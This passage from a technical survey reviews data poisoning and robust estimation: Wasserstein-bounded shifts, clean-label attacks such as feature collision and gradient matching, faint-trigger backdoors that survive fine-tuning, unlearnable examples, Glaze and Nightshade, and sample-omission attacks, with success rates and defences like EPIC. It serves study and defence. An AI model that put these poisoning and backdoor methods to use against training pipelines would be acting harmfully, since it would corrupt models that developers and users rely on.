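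### The best possible error when every sample may shift

Chao and Dobriban proved that the sample mean is not just adequate against W₂ shifts but exactly optimal, whatever the size of δ. No other estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error. They assume n samples with d coordinates and a total variance of at most dσ². An attacker who must move every sample by the same amount can raise the mean squared error to

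δ² + dσ²/n

and one who can coordinate different shifts across the sample can raise it to

(δ + σ√(d/n))²

With one coordinate, σ = 1, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the error is 0.01 without an attack, 0.0125 with the constant shift and 0.0225 with the coordinated one. The coordinated attacker checks whether the sample mean is above or below the true mean by chance and pushes it further in that direction, whereas a constant shift sometimes cancels the chance error. More data removes the chance error in both formulas, but δ² remains.

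They found the same for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from several inputs. If the attacker shifts only the outcomes, ordinary least squares has the best possible worst-case prediction error, and with unlimited data this error is again δ². Zhu and colleagues allow W₁ shifts to both inputs and outcomes, and their guarantee is much weaker. For fixed bounds on the data and the regression coefficients, the squared prediction error exceeds its minimum by at most on the order of √δ when δ is small. At δ = 0.01, √δ is 0.1 and δ² is 0.0001, though the two results rest on different assumptions.

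Estimating a density, the height of a distribution's curve at one point, is also more sensitive than estimating a mean. Chao and Dobriban's original upper and lower bounds for this problem did not meet. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the exact rate, derived with substantial help from the AI model GPT-5 Pro. For a W_r limit of δ and a density with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the best worst-case squared error is of order

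max{ n^(−2s/(2s+d)), δ^(2s/(s+1+d/r)) }

With d = 1 and s = r = 2, the attack contributes δ^(8/7). At δ = 0.01 that is 0.005, about fifty times the δ² for a mean. But the attack does not affect the rate until δ exceeds about n^(−0.7), which is 0.0016 for 10,000 samples.

The best estimator is again a standard one, which averages over a window around the point and gives nearby samples more weight. A larger δ requires a wider window, which makes small movements near the edge matter less.

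### Small shifts combined with gross corruption

Real data can be both shifted and partly replaced, for example when every sensor is miscalibrated and an attacker then replaces some of the readings. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an attacker who moves the samples by at most δ on average and also replaces a share η of them with arbitrary values.

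Neither the mean nor filtering is clearly safe here. The mean fails because of the replaced samples. Filtering looks for directions with too much variance, but small shifts alone can create such variance, as in the example where moving two samples raised it to 13.5. A filter's usual guarantee assumes that the samples the attacker did not replace have a normal amount of variance.

Pittas and Pensia proved that filtering works anyway. The argument is simplest when δ limits the average Euclidean movement:

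1. At most a share η of the samples can have moved further than δ/η, since otherwise the average would exceed δ.
2. Count these samples as outliers too. The filter now faces about twice as many outliers, which costs only a constant factor.
3. The remaining samples moved by at most δ/η each and by about δ on average, so their mean squared movement is of order δ²/η.
4. That much extra variance is what a share η of outliers would cause if it shifted the mean by δ. The filter therefore loses only a further error of order δ.

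With η = δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the samples move by more than 1, and the mean squared movement of the others is about 0.05.

The error is the sum of the errors that the two kinds of corruption would cause separately. It is of order η√log(1/η) + δ for data with normal-like tails and variance 1 in every direction, and of order √η + δ for data whose variance is at most 1. At η = δ = 0.05, these are 0.14 and 0.27, ignoring constants and sampling error. The algorithm differs from the one for replacement alone in only one parameter, so its user doesn't need to know which kind of corruption is present. Nietert and colleagues had already achieved √η + δ but suspected that no efficient algorithm could achieve the smaller error for normal data. Pittas and Pensia showed later the same year that one can.

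Pittas and Pensia also allowed a stronger attacker, whose average movement is limited in each direction separately. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 in each of 10,000 coordinates moves a sample by about 5 in Euclidean length, but by only about 0.04 on average along any one direction. The budget a change needs can therefore depend heavily on how distance is measured. Under the per-direction limit, the samples that moved furthest can differ between directions, so the simple argument no longer works. They proved that there is still one small set of samples whose removal makes the variance acceptable in every direction at once.

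Outliers do more harm when the aim is to recover the whole distribution. Nietert and colleagues measure the error in earth mover's distance after projecting the data onto any k dimensions. For data with variance at most 1 in every direction, their efficient algorithm achieves an error of √(kη) + δ, plus sampling error. With η = 0.01, the outlier term grows from 0.1 for k = 1 to 1 for k = 100, while the δ term does not change. Without outliers, the received data are already as good an estimate as any.

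Small shifts can do more harm in other tasks. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) considers the same two kinds of corruption when the task is to learn a rule that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. The unavoidable error from shifts then grows with √δ instead of δ, so in a fixed number of dimensions, making the shifts a hundred times smaller reduces this part of the error only tenfold.

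Most filters for this purpose also need information about the genuine data that a user may not have. Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, try to avoid this. Given the share of corrupted samples, their method discards that share so that the remaining data lie as far as possible, in W₁, from the full received dataset, because the samples whose removal changes the distribution most are likely to be outliers. Finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard, so they use approximations. They prove that the exact estimator is optimal for data with bounded covariance if the corruption consists of well-separated outliers and changes too local to distinguish. That guarantee may not cover an attacker who places fakes at a moderate distance, the tactic that evades ordinary filtering.

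### What norms miss about visibility

Attackers usually keep ε small so that people inspecting the data won't notice the changes. A norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is. An average limit is the least suitable, because it can permit a few glaring changes. If 10,000 images may change by 0.05 on average in ℓ∞, the attacker can rewrite 500 of them completely. Barni and Tondi note that in many applications people judge quality by the largest change, and they extend their analysis to that case.

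Even a limit on each image ignores where the changes are. Adding 0.03 to every pixel makes a picture slightly brighter. Adding 0.03 only to the pixels that spell out a word on a plain grey background has the same ℓ∞ norm, but a reader might make out the word. Conversely, shifting an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount of 1, yet the result looks the same. Distortion is even harder to measure in text, since no word is a small numerical distance from another. Counting changed words does not help much, because deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

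Labels further complicate the comparison because flipping them leaves the images unchanged. The input distortion is therefore zero, but anyone who sees a picture of a dog labeled "cat" can spot the mistake.

Measuring a change with a norm also requires the original sample, which an inspector often does not have. An inspector who has only the received data checks whether each sample looks plausible. A real photograph of one dog in place of another passes this check, although almost every pixel is different, and so would the substitutes in the attacks with about √n replacements. An inspector who has the originals can compare the files directly and find any change, however small its norm.

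## Experiments with small changes to training data

Most of the experiments below cap the change to each pixel at between 2/255 and 16/255 of its range. The most common cap is 8/255, or about 3%, which few people would notice in a photograph. With changes this small, an attacker can barely shift a mean, but a neural network has millions of parameters and can learn very faint regularities in its training data. Some researchers alter a few images so that the trained network makes one chosen mistake, while others alter nearly all of them so that the data become useless for training.

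### A problem with two levels

The attacker chooses the changes first, and the victim then trains on the result. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's task as

minimise L(t, y′; θ(Δ)) over Δ, where θ(Δ) minimises Σ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over θ

The loss L(x, y; θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ predicts the label y for the image x. In the outer problem, the attacker wants the trained network to give a target image t the wrong label y′. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the altered images xᵢ + Δᵢ, which keep their correct labels yᵢ. Each change must satisfy ‖Δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, and Δᵢ is zero for images outside the attacker's budget. The target is not in the training data, and the attacker never alters it.

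To solve this directly, the attacker would have to trace each pixel's influence on the final parameters through the whole training run. That is feasible for simple models but not for deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the answer by following training for only a few steps at a time, and was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from random initial parameters. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, would take over 500 days on their hardware.

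### Feature collision

An older and cheaper method ignores the training run altogether. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took advantage of a common shortcut called transfer learning. Developers often take a network that someone else has trained, freeze all its layers except the last, and train only that one for their own task. The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. The attacker picks a base image b, such as a dog, and looks for an image p that minimises

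‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term gives p almost the same features as the target t, which might be a fish. The second keeps p looking like the dog, so a person would label it "dog". To classify p as a dog, the last layer must shift the boundary between the classes, which usually puts t on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 dogs and 900 fish, plus one such image. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. It always succeeded partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues do not expect 100% success on transfer learning tasks in general. Strictly speaking, the attack adds a sample rather than changing an existing one, since the distortion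 limit applies to the difference between the new image and a base image that was never in the training set.

When the victim trains all the layers, one altered image is not enough. The early layers adapt until the altered dog has dog-like features again, and the target does not move in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using 50 altered images made from different base images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target. At 30% opacity, the overlay can change a pixel by up to 30% of its range, almost ten times the 8/255 limit, although it was often hard to see in images this small. The network was fairly weak, with an accuracy of 74.5% before the attack, and started from pretrained parameters.

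These early attacks assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended them to unknown networks by surrounding the target with several altered images in feature space. Neither method works when the victim trains a network from scratch. On a benchmark that Geiping and colleagues cite, with 1% of the images altered by up to 8/255, each succeeded in about 1% of cases.

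### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues found a substitute that does work from scratch. A network trains in small steps, each of which changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, written ∇L, gives this direction. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, the network would simply memorise it. Gradient matching imitates the effect of that mislabelled image without including it. The attacker alters other images so that their combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

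1 − cos( ∇L(t, y′; θ), Σ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) )

where the sum covers the altered images and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. Each step the victim takes to fit the altered images then also pushes the network towards the attacker's label.

Geiping and colleagues proved that training lowers the attacker's loss at every step if the steps are small enough and the overall training gradient keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss. The attacker can't guarantee the second condition because they optimise the match between the two gradients only for the parameters of one already trained network. In an experiment, the average agreement between the gradients stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

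On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with 1% of the images altered by up to 16/255, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. These figures come from only ten targets, each tried on eight networks. With a limit of 8/255 and 100 targets, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time with the same limit and a much smaller share of altered images, perhaps because larger photographs have more pixels to change. Preparing the ImageNet attack took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

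Attacks prepared on one type of network often fail on another. Altered images made for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, succeeded only 8% of the time on VGG11, which has a different architecture. The success rate rose to 35% when the attacker prepared the images using several types of network. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 32/255, to Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose model they could not inspect. The resulting model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

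### Backdoors with a faint trigger

Early backdoor attacks added a trigger, a pattern that later causes the error, to images from other classes and relabelled those images as the target class, so anyone checking the labels could find the mislabelled images. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) changed no labels and added a faint pattern only to images already in the target class.

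Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder, because the network can recognise a handwritten 3 by its shape and has little need for the pattern. Barni and colleagues therefore had to alter a large part of the class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added a gradual brightening from left to right to 30% of one digit's images. The network then mistook other digits with this pattern for that digit in 49% to 73% of cases, depending on the digit chosen. Doubling the pattern's strength after training raised this to between 77% and 88%. Success dropped quickly when they altered less than 20% of the class. If the attacker alters too many images, however, the network may depend on the pattern and fail to recognise clean images of the class.

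The attack also worked on German traffic signs, though often only with a much stronger pattern at test time. Barni and colleagues' averages for these signs cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

| Attack | Training data | Limit per pixel | Images altered or added | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, last layer trained | 1,800 dogs and fish | 2/255 | 1 | 100% |
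| Feature collision with overlay, all layers trained | CIFAR-10 | none (30% overlay) | 50 (0.1%) | about 60% |
| Faint pattern, labels unchanged | MNIST | 30/255 | 30% of one class (3%) | 49–73% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1% | 45% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 1% | 90% |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.05% | 80% |

More recent work on backdoors is about making them last. Developers can often erase a backdoor by training the finished network a little further on clean images. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, argue that keeping the pixel changes small does not protect a backdoor from this. Further training on clean data will correct the network's response to an image with the trigger if its features are similar to those of many clean images. Their attack chooses changes, within a per-pixel limit, that give the image features rarely found in clean data.

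The attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded in over 99% of cases before any defence. After further training on clean images, its success rate was 50 to 85 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier attacks. Defences that remove suspicious neurons detected none. The attack changes labels, so it is not a clean-label attack.

### Why only some altered images matter

Outlier filters did little better than guessing as a defence against gradient matching, because the altered images lie among the clean ones in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that differential privacy, which limits the influence of each sample and adds noise during training, could reduce the attack's success rate to below 15%, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

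A better defence came from identifying which altered images cause the damage. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) examined attacks with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images and searched for the smallest group responsible for the result. The attack still worked with this group alone and failed without it. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, the group contained 8% of the altered images (40 images). When the victim trained only the last layer, the group contained around 90%.

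Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distortion limit. In a network trained from scratch, an altered image has to match a gradient with one component for every parameter, and most images can't get close enough with changes of at most ε. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so its gradient is much easier to match.

The effective images also give themselves away during training. Their gradients move away from those of their own class and towards that of the target. Since each starts from a different image, they don't resemble one another either. The defence, called EPIC, uses this isolation:

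1. Train normally for a number of passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, so that the gradient of every image is close to that of some representative.
3. Assign each image to its closest representative.
4. Delete every representative to which no other image was assigned, continue training, and repeat from step 2 at regular intervals.

On CIFAR-10, EPIC's mildest setting cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.50%. A stricter setting cut the success rate to 1% and accuracy to 89.71%. EPIC reduced the success rate of a refined form of feature collision aimed at the last layer from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy. It was less effective against a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent, whose success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%. Another defence, which trains the network on poisoned samples made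 by the defender, protected about equally well but took roughly six times as long.

Slow defences have often been tested on short training runs, which can understate how often attacks succeed. Gradient matching succeeded against undefended networks in 25% of cases after 40 passes through the data and in 45% after 200.

Yang and colleagues prove that deleting the isolated images has a limited effect on the training loss, but not that EPIC stops every attack within the distortion limit. An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to produce effective images with similar gradients, so that none of them is isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to require substantial resources and possibly be less effective, but they did not test it.

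### Making a whole dataset useless

EPIC relies on harmful images being exceptions, which they are not if a dataset's owner has altered every image before publishing. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for noise that would stop a network from learning anything useful from a set of photographs but keep them fit for people to look at.

As Lu and colleagues point out, an attacker in ordinary poisoning adds fake samples P to clean data S and has to influence a network trained on S ∪ P, whereas with unlearnable examples the network trains on P alone. They say this seemingly small difference can greatly affect an attack's design and performance.

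Huang and colleagues choose the noise δᵢ for each image by solving

min over θ of Σ min over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Both levels minimise the same loss, so the noise makes the images easier to classify. A network changes its parameters only to reduce its loss, so if the noise already brings the loss close to zero, the network has almost nothing left to learn from the images themselves.

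Noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class. With one pattern per class, the network can learn which pattern goes with which label, and it then fails on clean images. Random class-wide patterns also have this effect, but stopping training early defeats them. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise reduced accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 19.9% with separate noise for each image and to 16.4% with one pattern per class. Random guessing would give 10%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, class-wide noise reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Huang and colleagues made all this noise with ResNet-18, and it also worked on other types of network.

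Noise that increases the error failed in their experiments when each image had its own, although it seems the more obvious choice. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that later researchers got it to work by using 250 optimisation steps on each image instead of 20. According to the same paper, recent work suggests that all such noise gives the network a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label without recognising the object. The shortcut can be as small as a single altered pixel, as in a method described by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of such changes.

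### What happens when some images stay clean

People who publish photographs rarely control the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues tested this situation by adding noise to only a random part of CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also trained networks on only the images without noise. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 when each altered image had its own noise.

| Share of images with noise | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean images only |
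|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The noise's effect on the network nearly disappears when as few as a fifth of the images are clean. The noise still partly protects the other images, since including them in training raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

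The noise's effect depends heavily on whether the clean images belong to the same class as the noisy ones. When Huang and colleagues added noise to all the bird pictures and no others, the network failed to recognise birds but classified the other nine classes normally. In a face recognition system, each person is a class. With noise on all the training photographs of 50 people, the system recognised new photographs of them only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the 10,525 others. But if friends post unprotected pictures of someone, the system has clean examples of that person to learn from.

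Despite the noise, the system could also judge fairly well whether two photographs of these 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) likewise concludes that in a mixed dataset, the noise protects only those who use it.

Newer kinds of noise perform differently on mixed data. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that its method usually brings accuracy on mixed data closer than earlier methods did to the accuracy from the clean images alone, so the protected images add almost nothing. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that protected images can push accuracy below that level. When images with its noise replaced half of the training set, accuracy fell from 95.12% to 69.68%, although the clean half alone gave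 91.16%. If other researchers can reproduce this, collecting protected images would be worse than leaving them out, but a developer who could identify them would still get back to about 91% by deleting them.

### Ways around the noise

The publisher has to choose the noise before the developer chooses a training method. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened their noise. This method slightly changes each image in the way that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed images, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose back to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces noise that keeps the loss low even after such changes.

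Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, observed that a network first learns from both the picture and the noise, but its early layers then start to rely on the noise, which affects the later layers. They trained the network in stages that adapt to this, and defeated all the leading protections of the time. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) instead removes the noise with an image generator trained on unprotected pictures. This works regardless of how the developer trains afterwards.

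Pretrained networks are an even simpler way around the noise, as many developers use them anyway. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested older methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet. With a pretrained ResNet-18, the noise of Huang and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.1% to 61.8%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 55.7% to 55.5%. A pretrained network already has features that describe real objects, so it can link these to the labels and ignore the noise. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection returned.

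The paper's own method, BAIT, searches for noise that overrides the content of an image, so that a pretrained network labels a dog as, for example, a ship. This reduced accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to 20.8%, where guessing would give 1%, so the network still learned a good deal.

Zhang and colleagues compare 48 methods for making images unlearnable, including several for image generators. They rate only three as resistant to purification, which removes noise before training. Three others have evidence from outside their developers' laboratories, such as tests on commercial services or with human judges.

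### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists use similar tools against text-to-image models. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program that adds small changes to an artist's pictures before they go online. It is meant to stop imitators who train an existing model further on one artist's work. A model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style, and its imitations look recognisably different from the artist's work.

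*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, describes an attack meant to damage the base model for everyone. It reports that 50 altered images were very likely to make Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator of the time, draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The altered images look normal. They can also affect related ideas; for example, poisoning "fantasy art" changed the model's pictures of dragons. About 250 such attacks on different words left the model unable to produce meaningful images.

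These numbers are tiny for models that learn from hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues give two reasons. First, only a small part of the data concerns any one word. In a dataset of 600 million images, over 92% of the nouns they examined each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. That can still be almost 240,000 pictures, so rarity is only part of the explanation. Second, ordinary pictures of cars vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while Nightshade's images all push it in the same direction. Simply pairing pictures with the wrong captions took 500 to 1,000 images and would be easy to detect.

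The two tools therefore rely on different attack models. Nightshade needs a few strong samples in a huge dataset, while Glaze requires protection on most of the 10 to 20 pictures an imitator uses. Glaze is therefore likely to help an artist much less if many of their older, unprotected pictures are online.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, under conditions that favoured the tools, with every picture protected. They imitated ten artists, using 18 pictures from each, and asked people on a crowdwork platform to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected originals. All three tools failed against simple countermeasures, such as adding random noise and then enlarging the picture with an off-the-shelf program. The best imitations from protected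 pictures were as good as those from unprotected ones. Switching to a different standard training script made Glaze much less effective, even without any attempt to remove the protection.

Compression helped imitators less than adding noise did, because the enlarging program had learned to remove noise. Hönig and colleagues found that enlarging a compressed picture magnified the compression errors. Glaze's developers had claimed protection against JPEG compression followed by enlargement. But for tools that hide faces from recognition systems, Zhang and colleagues list JPEG compression among the things that weaken the protection.

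Mist's developers had tested their tool against an outdated purification model, and a more recent one removed the changes much more successfully. A picture published today must therefore also withstand programs developed later. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent, since an artist can't update a picture that someone has already downloaded.

Glaze's developers criticised an earlier purification method, IMPRESS, because its evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges and because it worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges and included five contemporary artists. However, few of the judges were probably artists, because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part. After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, Glaze's developers released Glaze 2.1, which protects against the specific methods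 in the study.

Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade. Shan and colleagues report that it resists a range of existing defences, but Zhang and colleagues place Nightshade and Glaze among the methods that have not been shown to resist countermeasures designed against them.

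## Removing samples without adding any

Filters and purification programs look for things that should not be in the data, such as a faint pattern or an image with an unusual gradient. An attacker who only deletes samples leaves nothing of that kind behind, because every remaining sample is genuine and correctly labeled. The deletions cause the learner to make errors by changing the proportions of the data.

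If an attacker deletes ten zeros from the toy data of 60 zeros and 40 ones, the remaining 90 numbers look exactly like an honest sample from a source that produces ones 44.4% of the time. Even someone who knows that the true probability is 0.40 would not find them odd, since chance alone moves the mean of 90 such numbers by about 0.05.

### Noticing that data are missing

If an attacker only deletes samples, a perfect filter leaves the data unchanged, and an imperfect one deletes more genuine samples, which may even help the attacker. For example, suppose an attacker has deleted most of the dog pictures that resemble a certain target. The remaining ones now have mostly cats as neighbours, so a filter that discards samples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours would delete these dogs too.

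To detect removed samples, a defender needs information from outside the dataset. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) mentions one source, the dataset's expected size, and leaves defences to later research. Comparing the number of samples with the expected size shows how many are missing but not which ones. This doesn't help if nobody knows the expected size, as with data gathered from the web, or if the attacker deletes samples before anyone counts them. Comparing the dataset with a complete copy that the attacker cannot access identifies every missing sample.

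A second sample, collected independently from the same source, can also reveal a loss. If an attacker deletes the 20 dogs closest to a target from a set of 200 dog and 200 cat images, 180 dogs remain among 380 images. The number of dogs would vary by about 10 by chance, so 180 looks normal. But a second sample of 400 images should contain about 20 dogs in the region that the attacker emptied. The probability that unaltered data would contain none there is about e^(−20), or two in a billion.

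To find the gap left by removed samples, a defender who does not know the target must compare many regions of the data, using a measure of similarity close to the attacker's. A gap does not prove an attack, because samples can also be missing when uploads fail, curators delete duplicates, or people withdraw their data, sometimes as an organised group.

### Omission attacks on classifiers

Barash and colleagues delete training samples so that a learner misclassifies one chosen test item. They leave the item itself unchanged and aim to keep overall accuracy about the same. They delete at most √n of the n training samples, so the permitted share shrinks as datasets grow, from 20 of 400 samples (5%) to less than 0.5% of 50,000. This limit is of the same order as in the attacks that replace about √n samples.

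They compare three ways to choose the samples:

- The nearest-neighbour method deletes the samples closest to the target that do not carry the label the attacker wants. It requires no training runs.
- The greedy method tries each possible deletion, retrains the learner, keeps the deletion that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and repeats. Choosing 20 of 400 samples this way takes 7,810 training runs.
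- The genetic method starts from random sets of samples, then repeatedly mixes the two best sets and swaps in a few random samples. It scores whole sets, so it can find samples that matter only in combination.

The nearest-neighbour method is easiest to follow when the learner takes a majority vote among the five training samples closest to an item. With two classes and 20 deletions, the attack succeeds if the third-closest sample of the wrong class is nearer to the target than the 23rd-closest sample of the right class, so only targets deep inside their own class are safe.

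In the MNIST experiments, Barash and colleagues picked two digits at random and trained a learner on 200 images of each. They chose a test image that the learner classified correctly, deleted 20 training images, and retrained. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of learner and method. The genetic method succeeded every time against a small neural network whose configuration the attacker knew.

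| Data | Learner | Method | Learner known to attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | small neural network | genetic | yes | 100% |
| MNIST, two digits | small neural network | genetic | no | 27% |
| MNIST, two digits | small neural network | nearest-neighbour | no | 45% |
| IMDB film reviews | convolutional network | genetic | yes | 80% |
| 400 artificial points | decision tree | genetic | yes | 85% |
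| 400 artificial points | decision tree | nearest-neighbour | no | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | three pretrained networks | nearest-neighbour | no | 14–25% |

The fall from 100% to 27% is striking because the attacker's guess was nearly right. The victim had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the attacker planned the deletions on a network with two layers of 8. The genetic method evidently depends on details of one particular network, whereas the nearest-neighbour method depends only on most learners giving similar items similar labels, so it works better when the attacker does not know the learner.

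On CIFAR-10, the learners saw 250 images from each of ten classes, so the budget was 50 images. Barash and colleagues report success rates of 15% and 14% on two of the networks and compare them with an average of 8.5% for the same networks in an established benchmark of poisoning attacks. The benchmark attacks alter images instead of deleting them, so the comparison is between different attack models.

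A better comparison would be with random deletions, but the main results of Barash and colleagues do not include one. A classifier retrained on slightly different data changes some of its predictions anyway, and a CIFAR-10 network with so few training images misclassifies some test images without any attack. These effects could hardly explain a success rate of 100% on images that the learner had classified correctly, but they might explain part of a rate of 14%.

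### What the theorem about omission proves

Barash and colleagues also give a theorem about a target with the true label −1 and a ball around it that contains points with both labels. The attacker moves all the probability of the ball's −1 points onto its +1 points. The learner then trains on samples from the new distribution.

Deleting the −1 points in the ball scales up everything else in proportion, inside and outside the ball, which is subtractive contamination. It cannot move all of their probability to the +1 points in the ball. Suppose the ball holds 10% of the probability, half for each label. Moving the probability raises the share of the +1 points in the ball from 5% to 10%, while deletion raises it only to 5/95, or 5.3%. Barash and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker does not control the distribution. They point out that deletion still meets the theorem's condition, which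 requires only that the +1 points in the ball have more than a certain share.

That is correct, but the theorem guarantees very little. If the learner's error is at most 1%, it mislabels at most 1% of all points. The ball's +1 points make up 5% of all points, so the learner must label at least 4% as +1. This is the theorem's first claim, and it follows from the low error alone, with or without an attack.

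The claim also does not imply that the learner misclassifies the target. After the attack, the −1 points in the ball have probability zero, so the learner can give them either label without raising its error on the new distribution. The true labelling rule fits the remaining data perfectly, so a learner that returns this rule satisfies the theorem and still classifies the target correctly. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's statement that the attack succeeds with high probability against any successful learner of the kind the paper considers.

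After the deletion, the remaining samples fit both the true rule and a rule that labels the whole ball +1, so the learner must misclassify the target under one of them. Which one depends on how the learner labels regions without samples. Many learners give these regions the labels of nearby samples, which explains why the attack often works in practice.

The second claim is more useful. It limits the overall error after the attack to the learner's usual error plus the probability of the −1 points in the ball, which comes to 6% in the example. This fits the experiments, in which accuracy hardly changed.

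### Worst-case data dropping in regression

Statisticians also look for the deletions that would change a result most, though without an attacker in mind. For example, an economist might fit a linear regression and conclude from the sign of one coefficient that small loans raise business profits. If deleting a handful of households would reverse the sign, the conclusion may not hold for other people.

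Testing every set of samples that could be removed is impractical. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that testing every set of 16 samples out of 16,500, at one second per set, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a shortcut in 2020. Every sample starts with a weight of 1, and deleting it means lowering the weight to 0. The method calculates how fast the coefficient θ̂ changes as each weight wₙ begins to fall, and assumes that this rate stays constant:

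change from deleting a set ≈ −Σ ∂θ̂/∂wₙ, summed over the set

The derivative is the sample's influence. To find the worst set, one sorts the samples by influence and takes the top of the list.

On the toy data, this approximation is accurate for small deletions but not for large ones. The influence of each zero on the mean is (0 − 0.40)/100 = −0.004, so the formula predicts that deleting ten zeros raises the mean to 0.44, close to the true value of 0.444. For deleting all 60 zeros, it predicts a mean of 0.64, but the true value is 1.

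With this method, Broderick and colleagues found that deleting 15 of more than 16,500 households from an influential microcredit trial gave a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) write that removing less than 0.5% of samples is often enough to overturn the conclusions of highly influential economics studies.

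A statistically significant result can still be overturned by deleting a small share of the data. Significance tests account for chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of deleting a fixed share of the data does not shrink. For normal data, deleting the lowest 1% raises the mean by 0.027 standard deviations at any sample size. With 16,500 samples, the chance error of the mean is about 0.008 standard deviations. An effect three times that large is clearly significant, but someone who can choose which 1% of the data to delete can cancel it.

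#### Where the approximation fails

In linear regression, a sample's influence is the product of its residual (the gap between its outcome and the fitted line) and a measure of how unusual its inputs are. Huang, Burt and colleagues constructed realistic datasets in which this product is misleading.

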